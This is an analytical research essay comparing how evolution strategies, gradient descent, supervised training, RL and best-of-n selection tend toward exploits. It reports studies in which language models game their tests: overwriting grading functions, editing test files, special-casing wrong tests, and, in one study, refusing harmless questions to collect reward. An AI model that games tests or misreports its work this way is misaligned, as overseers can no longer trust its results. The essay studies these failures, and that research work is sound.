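ES has a bias that follows directly from its update rule. Let F(θ) be the score at parameters θ, and let J(θ) be the average score after adding normally distributed noise:

J(θ) = average of F(θ + σε).

Write z = θ + σε. Moving θ leaves the score at each point z unchanged and alters only p(z), the probability density of landing there. For normal noise, ∇p = p·(z − θ)/σ², which equals p·ε/σ. The gradient of the average is therefore

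∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · average of F(θ + σε) ε.

The ES update estimates exactly this quantity from a sample of noise vectors. ES thus climbs the average score of a cloud of networks around θ, as Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, emphasise. (Versions that replace scores with ranks climb a smoothed ranking instead.) For a smooth score and small noise,

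J(θ) ≈ F(θ) + (σ²/2) · (sum of the second derivatives of F).

The second derivatives are negative at a peak, and their magnitude is larger when the peak is sharper. If an exploit and an honest solution score the same, evolution strategies (ES) will favour the one on the broader peak.

Noise can even reverse a ranking. In an example with a single parameter, the background score is 0.5. Honest behaviour scores 0.8 across a plateau much wider than σ, and an exploit scores 1.0 on a spike that extends a distance w to either side of its centre. When θ is at the centre of the spike, a share s of the noisy samples lands on the spike, and the average score is 0.5 + 0.5s.

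| Half-width of the spike | Share of noise on the spike | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 38% | 0.69 |
| 0.84σ | 60% | 0.80 |
| 1σ | 68% | 0.84 |
| 2σ | 95% | 0.98 |

An exploit narrower than about 0.84σ loses to the honest plateau even though the exploit scores higher, while a broad exploit keeps nearly all its advantage.

Real networks have many parameters, which makes precise solutions more fragile. If the exploit requires each of twelve parameters to stay within 2σ of its central value, all twelve stay in range only 57% of the time, and the average score drops to 0.79. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues, 2020) shows that with n parameters the length of a typical perturbation is close to σ√n, or about 1,300σ in the Atari network with 1.7 million parameters. Many directions may have no effect on a given behaviour, so the exploit's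 fragility depends on how many parameters it relies on and how precisely they must be set.

Lehman and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated humanoid robot that learns to walk. They trained a network of about 167,000 parameters with ES, with a genetic algorithm and with TRPO, a policy-gradient RL method, and took ten solutions from each that scored around 6,000. They then perturbed each solution 1,000 times with the noise ES had used in training (σ = 0.02) and compared the median score with the original score. The ES solutions kept significantly more of their performance than the others. The TRPO solutions came second, although TRPO adds no noise to parameters.

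The experiment is unusually relevant here because it matches the methods on score, but it tests resistance to noise that only ES had trained with. It also did not measure whether robust gaits exploit the simulator less. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy and colleagues found no accuracy barrier on the straight line between ES and GRPO solutions, which raises further doubt that the solutions lie on separate peaks.

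Noise can also keep ES from reaching honest solutions. In one of Lehman and colleagues' toy landscapes, reward rises along a path that becomes narrower, and ES with large noise stops partway while ordinary gradient ascent reaches the end. If honest work requires precision and the exploit does not, ES will prefer the exploit. In another landscape, high reward surrounds a hole of zero reward. ES with σ = 0.16 settled in the middle of the hole, where the average reward over the cloud of perturbed networks was highest, although the network at the centre scored zero.

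### Survival of the flattest

Mutation can produce the same preference in a population that reproduces by copying. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) studied self-copying computer programs. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. When they competed pairs that differed in copying speed, the slower copiers could beat the faster ones if the mutation rate was high enough. The slower programs won because they tolerated mutations better, an effect called "survival of the flattest".

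When mutations are frequent, a type that copies itself slowly can outgrow a faster one if fewer of its mutations are harmful. Suppose a type makes r copies per generation, with an average of U mutations per copy, and a share h of those mutations is harmful. If the number of mutations follows a Poisson distribution, a share e^(−Uh) of the copies has no harmful mutations, so the type's effective growth is r·e^(−Uh). Take a fast type with r = 1.5 and h = 0.8, and a slow type with r = 1 and h = 0.4. At U = 0.5, effective growth is 1.00 for the fast type and 0.82 for the slow type. At U = 2, it is 0.30 for the fast type and 0.45 for the slow type.

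The effect does not appear in every system. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* describes competitions between simulated replicators on steep peaks and others on flat peaks, with comparable overall replication rates. The steep types won in all cases but one, and in that case the steep type was close to the mutation rate at which it could no longer maintain itself.

The genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues keeps an unmutated copy of its best member, so a narrow exploit can survive indefinitely even if almost every mutated descendant loses it. A developer who deploys the best member then deploys the exploit too. In Lehman and colleagues' comparison, the genetic algorithm's walking solutions were the least robust. The algorithm had needed much smaller mutations than ES because larger ones destabilised the search.

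### Gradient descent and flat minima

Gradient descent also tends to avoid sharp minima, for a different reason. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature λ, a step with learning rate α multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − αλ. If αλ is greater than 2, the distance grows with each step. A learning rate of 0.01 therefore prevents plain gradient descent from settling in any minimum with a curvature above 200. This effect limits how sharp the minimum can be, but it doesn't favor flatter minima among those within the limit.

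The noise from small batches may lead SGD to prefer some equally scoring solutions over others. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares SGD to a particle moving at a fixed temperature. If the noise were constant and equally strong in all directions, SGD would visit deeper and wider minima more often. Between two equally deep minima, the odds would depend on the square root of the ratio of their curvatures in each direction, so a minimum with a quarter of the curvature in ten directions would be 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as likely. Gradient noise in real networks varies with direction and position, so the actual preference may be much weaker or favor other minima.

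Researchers disagree on whether flatness indicates a better solution. Mingard and colleagues note that many studies link flatter minima to better performance on new data, whereas Peleg and Hein call the relevance of sharpness unclear. One difficulty is that the loss can curve differently at different weights that compute the same function. For example, a network might multiply its input by two weights, a and b, and have the loss (ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function with zero loss, but the sum of the second derivatives is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. Flatness therefore depends on how the weights encode a behaviour, so an exploit can be fragile to small weight changes in one network and robust to them in another that behaves identically.

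Breadth still matters for ES, because the noise acts on the actual parameters. ES will favour the encoding that is more robust to this noise, whatever behaviour it learns. The difficulty is greater for anyone who expects flatness to favour honesty. Theorists have proved that even in small networks learning a simple logical function, one of the flattest solutions can fail on every unseen input if the first layer has a bias term.

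### Evolution as a series of small gradient steps

Some writers on AI safety argue that mutation and selection amount to gradient descent when the steps are small. If this held in practice, the two searches would share their implicit bias, so they would tend to prefer the same solutions among those that score equally.

The mathematics behind the claim is sound for a simple case. Start with parameters θ, where the score has gradient g, and add a small mutation σε. The score changes by approximately σ g·ε. Keep the mutant if it scores higher and discard it otherwise. Sideways movements cancel on average, and the mean displacement is

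σ/√(2π) · g/|g|,

or about 0.4σ straight uphill. If σ is half as large and there are twice as many steps, the total climb stays the same while the random sideways drift shrinks by a factor of √2. In the limit, the path is that of gradient ascent.

However, gradient ascent slows down where the slope is gentle, while mutation and selection climb at the same average rate on any slope, as long as the scores are exact. The same insensitivity to the size of an advantage let copying spread an exploit so quickly even though it barely raised the score.

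The limit is also far from practical searches in large networks. In the network with 1.7 million parameters, an accepted mutation moves about 1,300σ in total but only 0.8σ uphill on average. The approximation requires the score to be nearly linear over the full length of the mutation. A pass-or-fail test violates this condition because its score is flat except where it jumps. A large mutation can land beyond a jump, but the gradient on the flat part is zero and so doesn't show that the jump exists. A population can also split into lineages that explore different solutions, whereas gradient descent follows a single path.

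Raisbeck and colleagues prove a related result for ES. As the number of parameters grows, its update approaches that of finite differences, a method that estimates a slope by comparing scores at nearby points. They conclude that the distinctions Lehman and colleagues draw fade in large networks. But they compare the two methods at the same perturbation size, σ, and agree that the shared update follows the true gradient only when σ is small. Lehman and colleagues likewise say that ES behaves like finite differences when σ is small, but their humanoid results suggest that σ = 0.02 was too large, because noise of this size badly damaged solutions from the other methods.

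### Whether the exploit is simpler or broader

These biases favour simple functions, large volumes or robust parameter settings rather than honesty as such, so their effect on test-gaming depends on which solution has those properties. The same comparison underlies arguments about whether a scheming model would be simpler than an honest one.

A preference for simple solutions usually works against memorising the answers. A lookup table needs an entry for every test case, while a general method stays the same length. If the method takes 400 bits to describe and each stored answer takes 20, the table is shorter for fewer than 20 tests, but for 1,000 tests it takes 20,000 bits. This is consistent with the guess-and-check experiments, where networks that fitted the training images and failed on the rest were possible but rare.

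Chiang's slides also suggest a case in the other direction. Image classifiers are often vulnerable to adversarial examples, in which tiny changes to an image change the classifier's answer. A classifier with this weakness can score as well on ordinary test images as one without it. Chiang and colleagues compare two decision boundaries, one with more than 10,000 times the volume of the other, and ask whether such a difference makes networks inherently fragile. If the fragile boundary has the larger volume, random sampling would choose the robust one less than once in 10,000 runs, and an optimiser that favoured the robust one tenfold would still choose it only about once in 1,000.

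## Gradient descent on fixed examples

In gradient descent on fixed examples, also called supervised training, the model's answers don't affect which examples come next or what their target outputs are. The model therefore cannot find a trick by chance, be rewarded for it and repeat it. The CoastRunners agent found its lagoon by steering into it, but a classifier trained on a fixed set of photographs sees the same photographs whatever it answers.

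Supervised training can still produce a system that games its test. The model may learn a feature that predicts the targets in the training data but not in actual use. If its loss depends on another network, the gradient may lead the model to exploit that network's weaknesses. The model may also learn about gaming from its training data.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a standard fully connected network was trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network learned to go by position instead of shape. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement,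 so testing it on more of them would not have revealed the problem. When position no longer predicted the shape, it did no better than chance.

In a well-known case from medicine, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*) trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

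Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and only 1.2% of NIH's. Roughly nine in ten X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and four in five without it came from NIH, so a rule that uses only the hospital reaches an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from either hospital. It could use a metal token that technicians place on the patient, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. Within a single hospital, where knowing the source doesn't help, the pneumonia model's AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

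Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation by assembling five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They varied only how unevenly the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals and kept the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
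| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The two tests rank the five models in opposite orders, so a developer who picked the model with the best score on the other test would have picked the worst one for Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set contained only 39 pneumonia cases. Still, the controlled comparison shows that a flaw in the data causes the exploit. It doesn't show that another search process would have avoided it, because every model in the study learned by gradient descent.

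Some theoretical work addresses why gradient descent learns shortcuts so readily. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study inputs of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct label is y = −x₁x₂, and a third number, x₃, equals the label with probability 1 − λ. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone correlates with the label, but the average of y·x₃ is 1 − 2λ, or 0.98 if λ is 0.01. A small step towards using x₃ therefore reduces the loss immediately, while x₁ and x₂ help only in combination.

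In a two-layer network, the shortcut provably grows exponentially fast and then hinders learning of the correct rule. Under the logistic loss, each example's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m measures how confidently the network gives the right label. This factor is 0.5 at m = 0, where the network favors neither label, and 0.007 at m = 5. Once the shortcut has made the network confident on most examples, those examples contribute almost nothing to learning the correct rule. The trained network is nearly always right where the shortcut agrees with the label and nearly always wrong where it doesn't, even with roughly as much data as it would need to learn the rule if x₃ were uninformative.

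The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows. When λ stays constant, the paper gives preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule but also keeps the shortcut. The search process could matter here. Chiang and colleagues' guess-and-check search would reject a network that relied on x₃ alone, because such a network misclassifies a share λ of the training examples. It could still accept one that used the shortcut and memorised the exceptions.

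### When the gradient runs through the evaluator

Sometimes the score comes from another neural network, such as a model that rates images. If a generator with parameters θ produces an image y, and the evaluator gives it the score E(y), the chain rule gives

∇_θ E = (∂y/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_y E.

The last factor, ∇_y E, gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the score fastest. If the evaluator responds to a pattern that no human would notice, the gradient contains that pattern from the first step, even if the generator has never produced it. The formula for the chance of finding an exploit in n tries doesn't apply, because the exploit doesn't have to be found by sampling.

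The difference can be large. Suppose an image consists of 786,432 numbers (512 × 512 pixels in three colours), and changing any one of them by 0.01 moves the rating by 0.00001. If each changes by 0.01 in the direction of the gradient, the rating rises by about 7.9. If they change by the same amount in random directions, the effects mostly cancel and the rating typically moves by about 0.009.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) documented an early case. CycleGAN trains one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs. Part of the loss measures how far the reconstructed photograph is from the original, and the designers hoped this would make the maps preserve the meaning of the scene. But photographs with different roof colours or tree positions can correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map doesn't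 contain enough information to reconstruct the original photograph exactly.

The system, trained on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, reconstructed the photographs almost perfectly from maps that appeared to lack the necessary details. In one case it restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed the roof as plain grey. The first network had hidden the details in the map as a faint, high-frequency signal. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map damaged the reconstruction nearly as badly as far stronger noise did, and compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction.

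Chu and colleagues also used gradient descent to find a barely visible change to a map that made the second network output a photograph of their choice. The change they needed got smaller as CycleGAN's training went on, so the second network was becoming easier to manipulate, as one would expect when both networks are trained to reduce the same reconstruction loss. The study shows how the exploit works but does not compare gradient descent with a search that lacks access to the gradient.

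Developers of image generators now face the same choice. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods, including ReFL, that pass a reward model's gradient back into the generator. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that ReFL quickly raised the reward but produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise. Some researchers have suggested that direct access to the gradient makes such methods more prone to exploits than RL. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions this hypothesis, but finds that RL also exploits a wide range of image rewards and produces unrealistic pictures full of artefacts.

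Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, compared the two approaches on the same reward. They trained a fast image generator to match a slower one, and scored the match with image-recognition networks that a gradient can pass through. Some runs used PPO, an RL method, and others passed the gradient straight back to the fast generator. They measured image quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better.

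| Data and reward | RL | Direct gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one scoring network | 18.84 | 21.72 |
| ImageNet, four scoring networks | 18.60 | 19.76 |
| COCO, one scoring network | 27.42 | 31.82 |
| COCO, four scoring networks | 26.36 | 29.56 |

RL did better every time, though on ImageNet the gaps are not much larger than the variation between runs. The direct-gradient runs were also handicapped because they passed the gradient through only part of the image-generation process, to fit in memory, and generated images without random noise. FID does not count exploits, and the comparison did not match the runs on the reward they reached. When RL training continued after image quality had levelled off, the reward kept rising and its images developed artefacts too.

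In theory, the two methods' results should not differ greatly. Both estimate the same gradient on average if they use the same random generation process, as Tighkhorshid and colleagues point out. RL estimates it from sampled rewards, with more noise, so it follows the evaluator's weaknesses less exactly. However, McAllister and colleagues found that in one RL method the noise made features that the reward ignores drift at random, and that long training introduced artefacts.

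Another remedy is to smooth the evaluator. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) observes that reward models tend to be unreliable where their output changes sharply, and reports less reward hacking when the gradient comes from a flattened version of the reward model. This resembles the averaging that steers evolution strategies away from narrow peaks, so gradient-based training may be able to get some of the same protection.

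### Learning to game from text

A language model can pick up exploits from examples in its training text, even if its loss has no flaw. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested a weaker influence at the AI company Anthropic, documents that discuss reward hacking but never demonstrate it. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 149.9 million tokens of documents describing a fictional world in which Anthropic's model Claude always hacks its reward when it can, and another 92.3 million tokens describing a Claude that never does.

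They continued training several pretrained models on one collection or the other, then gave the models tasks with some incentive to cheat. Each baseline was the same model without the extra documents. The table shows how often the two most capable models hacked.

| Model | No extra documents | Documents in which Claude hacks | Documents in which Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
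| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The smaller models were less consistent. One did not hack more after the first collection, and another did not hack less after the second. Many of the criteria were also vague, such as whether a text used pretentious language. In a stricter test, the model could overwrite the function that graded its code. After a little more training on answer format, the Haiku model that had read about a hacking Claude tried this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the baseline.

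More realistic further training reduced these overwrites to zero or close to it and left only small effects on milder behaviour. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, and their training documents contained far more about reward hacking, in a more concentrated form, than ordinary training data would. But the documents changed how likely the model was to try an exploit even though the loss only measured how well it predicted the text and never rewarded a hack.

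Other training data include demonstrations of exploits. Taylor and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called School of Reward Hacks, which *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes as 1,073 tasks of 35 types, including 100 coding tasks. In the coding tasks, a hack is any way of passing the tests without solving the problem, such as writing the expected test results into the program. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and several smaller models on answers that exploit the scoring method, so gradient descent did not have to discover the exploits. The models then exploited scoring methods in new settings as well.

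### Honest answers with suspect reasoning

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) found that removing every hack from the training data can fail to prevent test-gaming. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the listed test cases was wrong, so that only a program with a special case for that test could pass them all. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if that required a special case, and 28% of its answers included one. The researchers drew ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones and checked them by hand, which left 146.

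They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these answers and the reasoning that preceded them, but left out the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before fine-tuning. When they kept the system prompt in the training data, hacking fell.

The likely cause is the reasoning. Half of the 146 answers mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them, although all of them ended in an honest program. Write r for the reasoning, a for the final answer and x for the problem. The loss on one example is

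−log π(r, a | x) = −log π(r | x) − log π(a | x, r).

The filter looks only at a, but training makes both r and a more likely.

An invented example shows how hacking can rise as a result. Suppose that under the system prompt, the model's reasoning focuses on the tests half the time. It hacks 40% of the time after such reasoning and 2% of the time after other reasoning. Once the filter has removed all hacks, 38% of the remaining answers contain test-focused reasoning. Without the prompt, the original model reasons this way 10% of the time, so it hacks in 5.8% of cases. If fine-tuning raises that share to 38% and cuts the two hacking rates to 30% and 1%, the model hacks in 12% of cases, even though it is less likely to hack after either kind of reasoning.

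A model that already focused on the tests 60% of the time would fall from 25% to 12%. Azarbal and colleagues saw both patterns when they trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates, hacked less. All of them hacked more than when the system prompt stayed in the training data.

The experiment covered one type of coding task and a multiple-choice variant of it. It did not include a training run on the final answers alone, which would show whether the reasoning is responsible. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. Still, the result means that imitation isn't automatically safe, even when every imitated answer is correct. A developer who trains a small model on a larger model's filtered answers also passes on whatever reasoning came with them.

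### The missing feedback loop

What supervised training lacks is repeated feedback between the system's own discoveries and its score. Suppose a share c of the training answers are hacks, and the model produces hacks with probability q. The average loss on this choice is

−c log q − (1 − c) log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = c. If 1.2% of the examples are hacks, a perfect imitator hacks 1.2% of the time, and further passes over the data don't push it higher. In RL there is no such fixed point, because each success makes the exploit more common in the next batch.

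In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when one kind of training follows the other. Their task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit the problem file and the test file, so it can pass without solving the puzzle, by changing the target or making the test accept anything. The researchers collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which got through because the filter was the same flawed test.

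Models fine-tuned on this data still almost never hacked. The researchers then trained them with GRPO, rewarding them mainly for passing the test, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking in 96.3% of cases. The same model had not learned to hack when trained with RL without the fine-tuning. The model therefore got the exploit from the examples, and RL made it use the exploit more often. The hacking also carried over to other coding benchmarks.

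The result depends on the model. Two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tested learned to hack from RL alone, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked even after fine-tuning on the examples. The main comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned only on clean data, so some of the effect might come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the hacks in the data. A further experiment with three smaller models makes this less likely. Every run used 2,000 examples, but the models began hacking later in RL when 5% of the examples were hacks than when 10% or 20% were.

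Other experiments find that RL preserves or strengthens the effects of supervised training. Hu and colleagues found that the effects of their documents tended to survive RL better than they survived further supervised training. They attribute this to supervised training using answers from outside the model, while RL uses the model's own. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used similar documents to tell copies of a model opposite things about what its grader rewards. Later versions of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run followed these supposed preferences more closely than earlier versions did. This increase is the effect that did not reproduce on Olmo 3.

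Developers can also build the missing feedback loop out of supervised steps, by repeatedly sampling answers from a model, keeping those that pass a test and training the model on them. If hacks always pass and honest answers pass half the time, each round doubles the ratio of hacks to honest answers. Hacks that start as 1.2% of answers then become the majority after seven rounds, even though each round only trains the model to imitate fixed examples.

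## Reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection on the same flawed score

Best-of-n and RL both sample answers from a model and favour those that score well. RL also updates the model, so each round of answers builds on the last, while best-of-n always samples from the original model. Comparing the two on the same flawed score therefore shows what the training loop adds to selection alone.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made this comparison at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked with reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reward instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models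 with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

A language model with 1.2 billion parameters was then optimised against a proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. Neither method used the gold reward. If the gold reward falls while the proxy score rises, the search is exploiting the proxy's errors.

### How far best-of-n moves a model

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the original model by KL divergence, which for best-of-n follows from a short calculation. Rank the model's possible answers by proxy score, and let u be the share of answers that score lower than a given one. For a single random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n answers lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n thus makes an answer at rank u more likely by a factor of nuⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over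 the answers it selects:

KL = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n under the density nuⁿ⁻¹. The formula is only an upper bound in general because this calculation assumes that no two answers tie.

Under best-of-n selection, the divergence grows very slowly with the number of samples. A thousand samples give 5.9 nats and 60,000 give 10. Under RL, each step starts from the model that the previous step produced, and Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

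### The two curves

The gold reward first rose and then fell under both methods. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold reward set to zero at the start, these curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

RL: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods. The constant b, which controls the decline, shrinks as the proxy model gets larger. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. The RL curve probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

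The formulas imply that the RL curve declines more gradually after its peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The RL curve returns to zero at e times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. If the best-of-n curve for some proxy peaked at 16 samples (1.835 nats), the gain would fall to zero at 7.3 nats, or about 4,200 samples.

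However, KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing how much the two methods have optimised, and Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare different methods in this way. RL needed far more divergence than best-of-n did, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. Some changes to a model's outputs increase the divergence but are unrelated to the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

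The methods' curves looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores instead. RL had the larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but it later reached a higher peak in gold reward than best-of-n. Which method games more at a given proxy score therefore depends on the score chosen.

Some of the gap between the proxy score and the gold reward is harmless noise. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random error with the same variance, and both are normally distributed, the average gold reward rises by half a point for each point of proxy score and never falls. The observed fall means strong optimisation reached answers on which the proxy was systematically wrong.

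### When more samples make answers worse

Best-of-n can produce the same rise and fall without any training. Suppose the top 5% of answers by proxy score are exploits worth 0, the next 45% are good answers worth 1, and the bottom half are worth 0. Best-of-n returns a good answer with probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ.

| Samples | Chance of a good answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 16 | 44% |
| 64 | 4% |

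Four samples are best here, and sixteen are slightly worse than one.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. The four possible outcomes are steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall (reward hacking), and a fall followed by a rise, which they call reward grokking.

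The theorem is stated too broadly, for any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score falls between the 10th and 50th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward is then 0.41 with one sample, 0.09 with ten, 0.68 with 200 and 0.14 with 2,000, so it falls, rises and falls again. For best-of-n, the result holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. This condition is plausible for a proxy that is accurate over most of its range and wrong at the top, but a proxy with several flaws could violate it.

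Khalaf and colleagues also tested small proxy reward models on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. With some proxies, the true reward peaked and then fell as n grew. Two methods could keep it at the peak: choosing a smaller n, or using soft best-of-n, which picks an answer at random but favors higher-scoring ones. Both methods weaken the selection and need some true scores for calibration. Where selecting by the proxy lowered the true reward at every n, the best choice was not to select at all.

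### The most reward for a given divergence

RL with a KL penalty has an ideal solution against which one can judge any method. If p is the original model, r the reward and β the weight of the penalty, the best possible policy is

π(y) = p(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated exactly how much reward this policy gains. Taking logarithms gives log(π/p) = r/β − log Z. The average of the left side is KL(π‖p) over answers from π, and −KL(p‖π) over answers from p. Subtracting one average from the other removes log Z:

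gain in average reward = β · [KL(π‖p) + KL(p‖π)].

They estimated this limit for a summarisation task and a safety task, and compared best-of-n, PPO and GRPO with it. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every divergence they tested, up to 10,000 samples. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings. This supports the earlier finding that RL changes a model in many ways that do not raise its score. They did not measure gaming, because they judged each method by the same reward it had optimised.

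The formula for π also shows why a weak penalty makes exploits more likely. If the proxy overrates an answer by one point, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of that answer relative to other answers by e^(1/β), compared with correct scores. This factor is 2.7 for β = 1 and 148 for β = 0.2. Any method that reached the ideal policy would have the same error, so differences in gaming between methods with the same reward and penalty must come from how they fall short of that policy.

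### What training adds to selection

When a test returns only pass or fail, the ideal RL policy keeps the original relative odds of answers with equal rewards. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a prompt pass honestly, 10% pass with a hack and the rest fail. A quarter of its passing answers are then hacks. Best-of-n, with ties broken at random, keeps that share at a quarter however large n becomes, although hacks rise from 10% to 25% of all answers as failures disappear. The ideal RL policy does the same as its penalty shrinks.

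*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested how actual RL departs from this pattern. It trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The test accepted the correct product and one wrong answer per problem. The number of errors in the test was the same in every run, but in some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others several or all problems shared one.

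Before RL, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong on average. After training, this rate was 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem and 16.0% when one wrong answer was accepted on all of them. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. The 16.0% average is uncertain because it comes from ten runs, one of which ended at 56%. The median run finished slightly below the starting rate.

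Shared parameters cause this dependence. When a wrong answer is accepted on one problem, the network becomes more likely to give it on the others too, and when it is rejected, the network becomes less likely to. Training therefore reinforces an exploit that works on almost every problem and suppresses one that works on only a single problem. As a control, the researchers gave each problem its own separate parameters, and the dependence disappeared.

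Best-of-n selection leaves the model unchanged, so selecting an exploit on one prompt doesn't make it more likely on the next, as reinforcing it with RL can. Whether RL games the same test more than best-of-n does may therefore depend on how many tasks the exploit works on. Exiting a program before the tests run would pass on many coding tasks, so RL has more opportunity to amplify that exploit than one that relies on an error in a single task's expected output.

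### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO

RL methods also differ from one another. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them on Qwen3-VL, a family of models that answer questions about images. The reward gave +5 for the exact refusal phrase "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" and −1 for other answers. Answers that contained "sorry" or "cannot" without the full phrase got +1, and long answers lost points. A larger model then judged whether each answer was hacking, such as refusing a harmless question.

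GRPO produced hacking in 48–53% of answers, depending on model size, and RLOO in 67–68%. DAPO's rate fell as model size increased. It was 67.2% with 2 billion parameters, about the same as RLOO's, then 48.5% with 4 billion and 45.5% with 8 billion, where it was the lowest of the three methods.

RLOO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other answers in its group from its own reward. Yao and colleagues suggest that this passes the extreme reward on to the model efficiently, whereas GRPO dilutes it by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight gets +5 and the rest get −1, the winner's advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.6 under GRPO. If four get +5, each winner's advantage is 3.4 under RLOO and 1 under GRPO.

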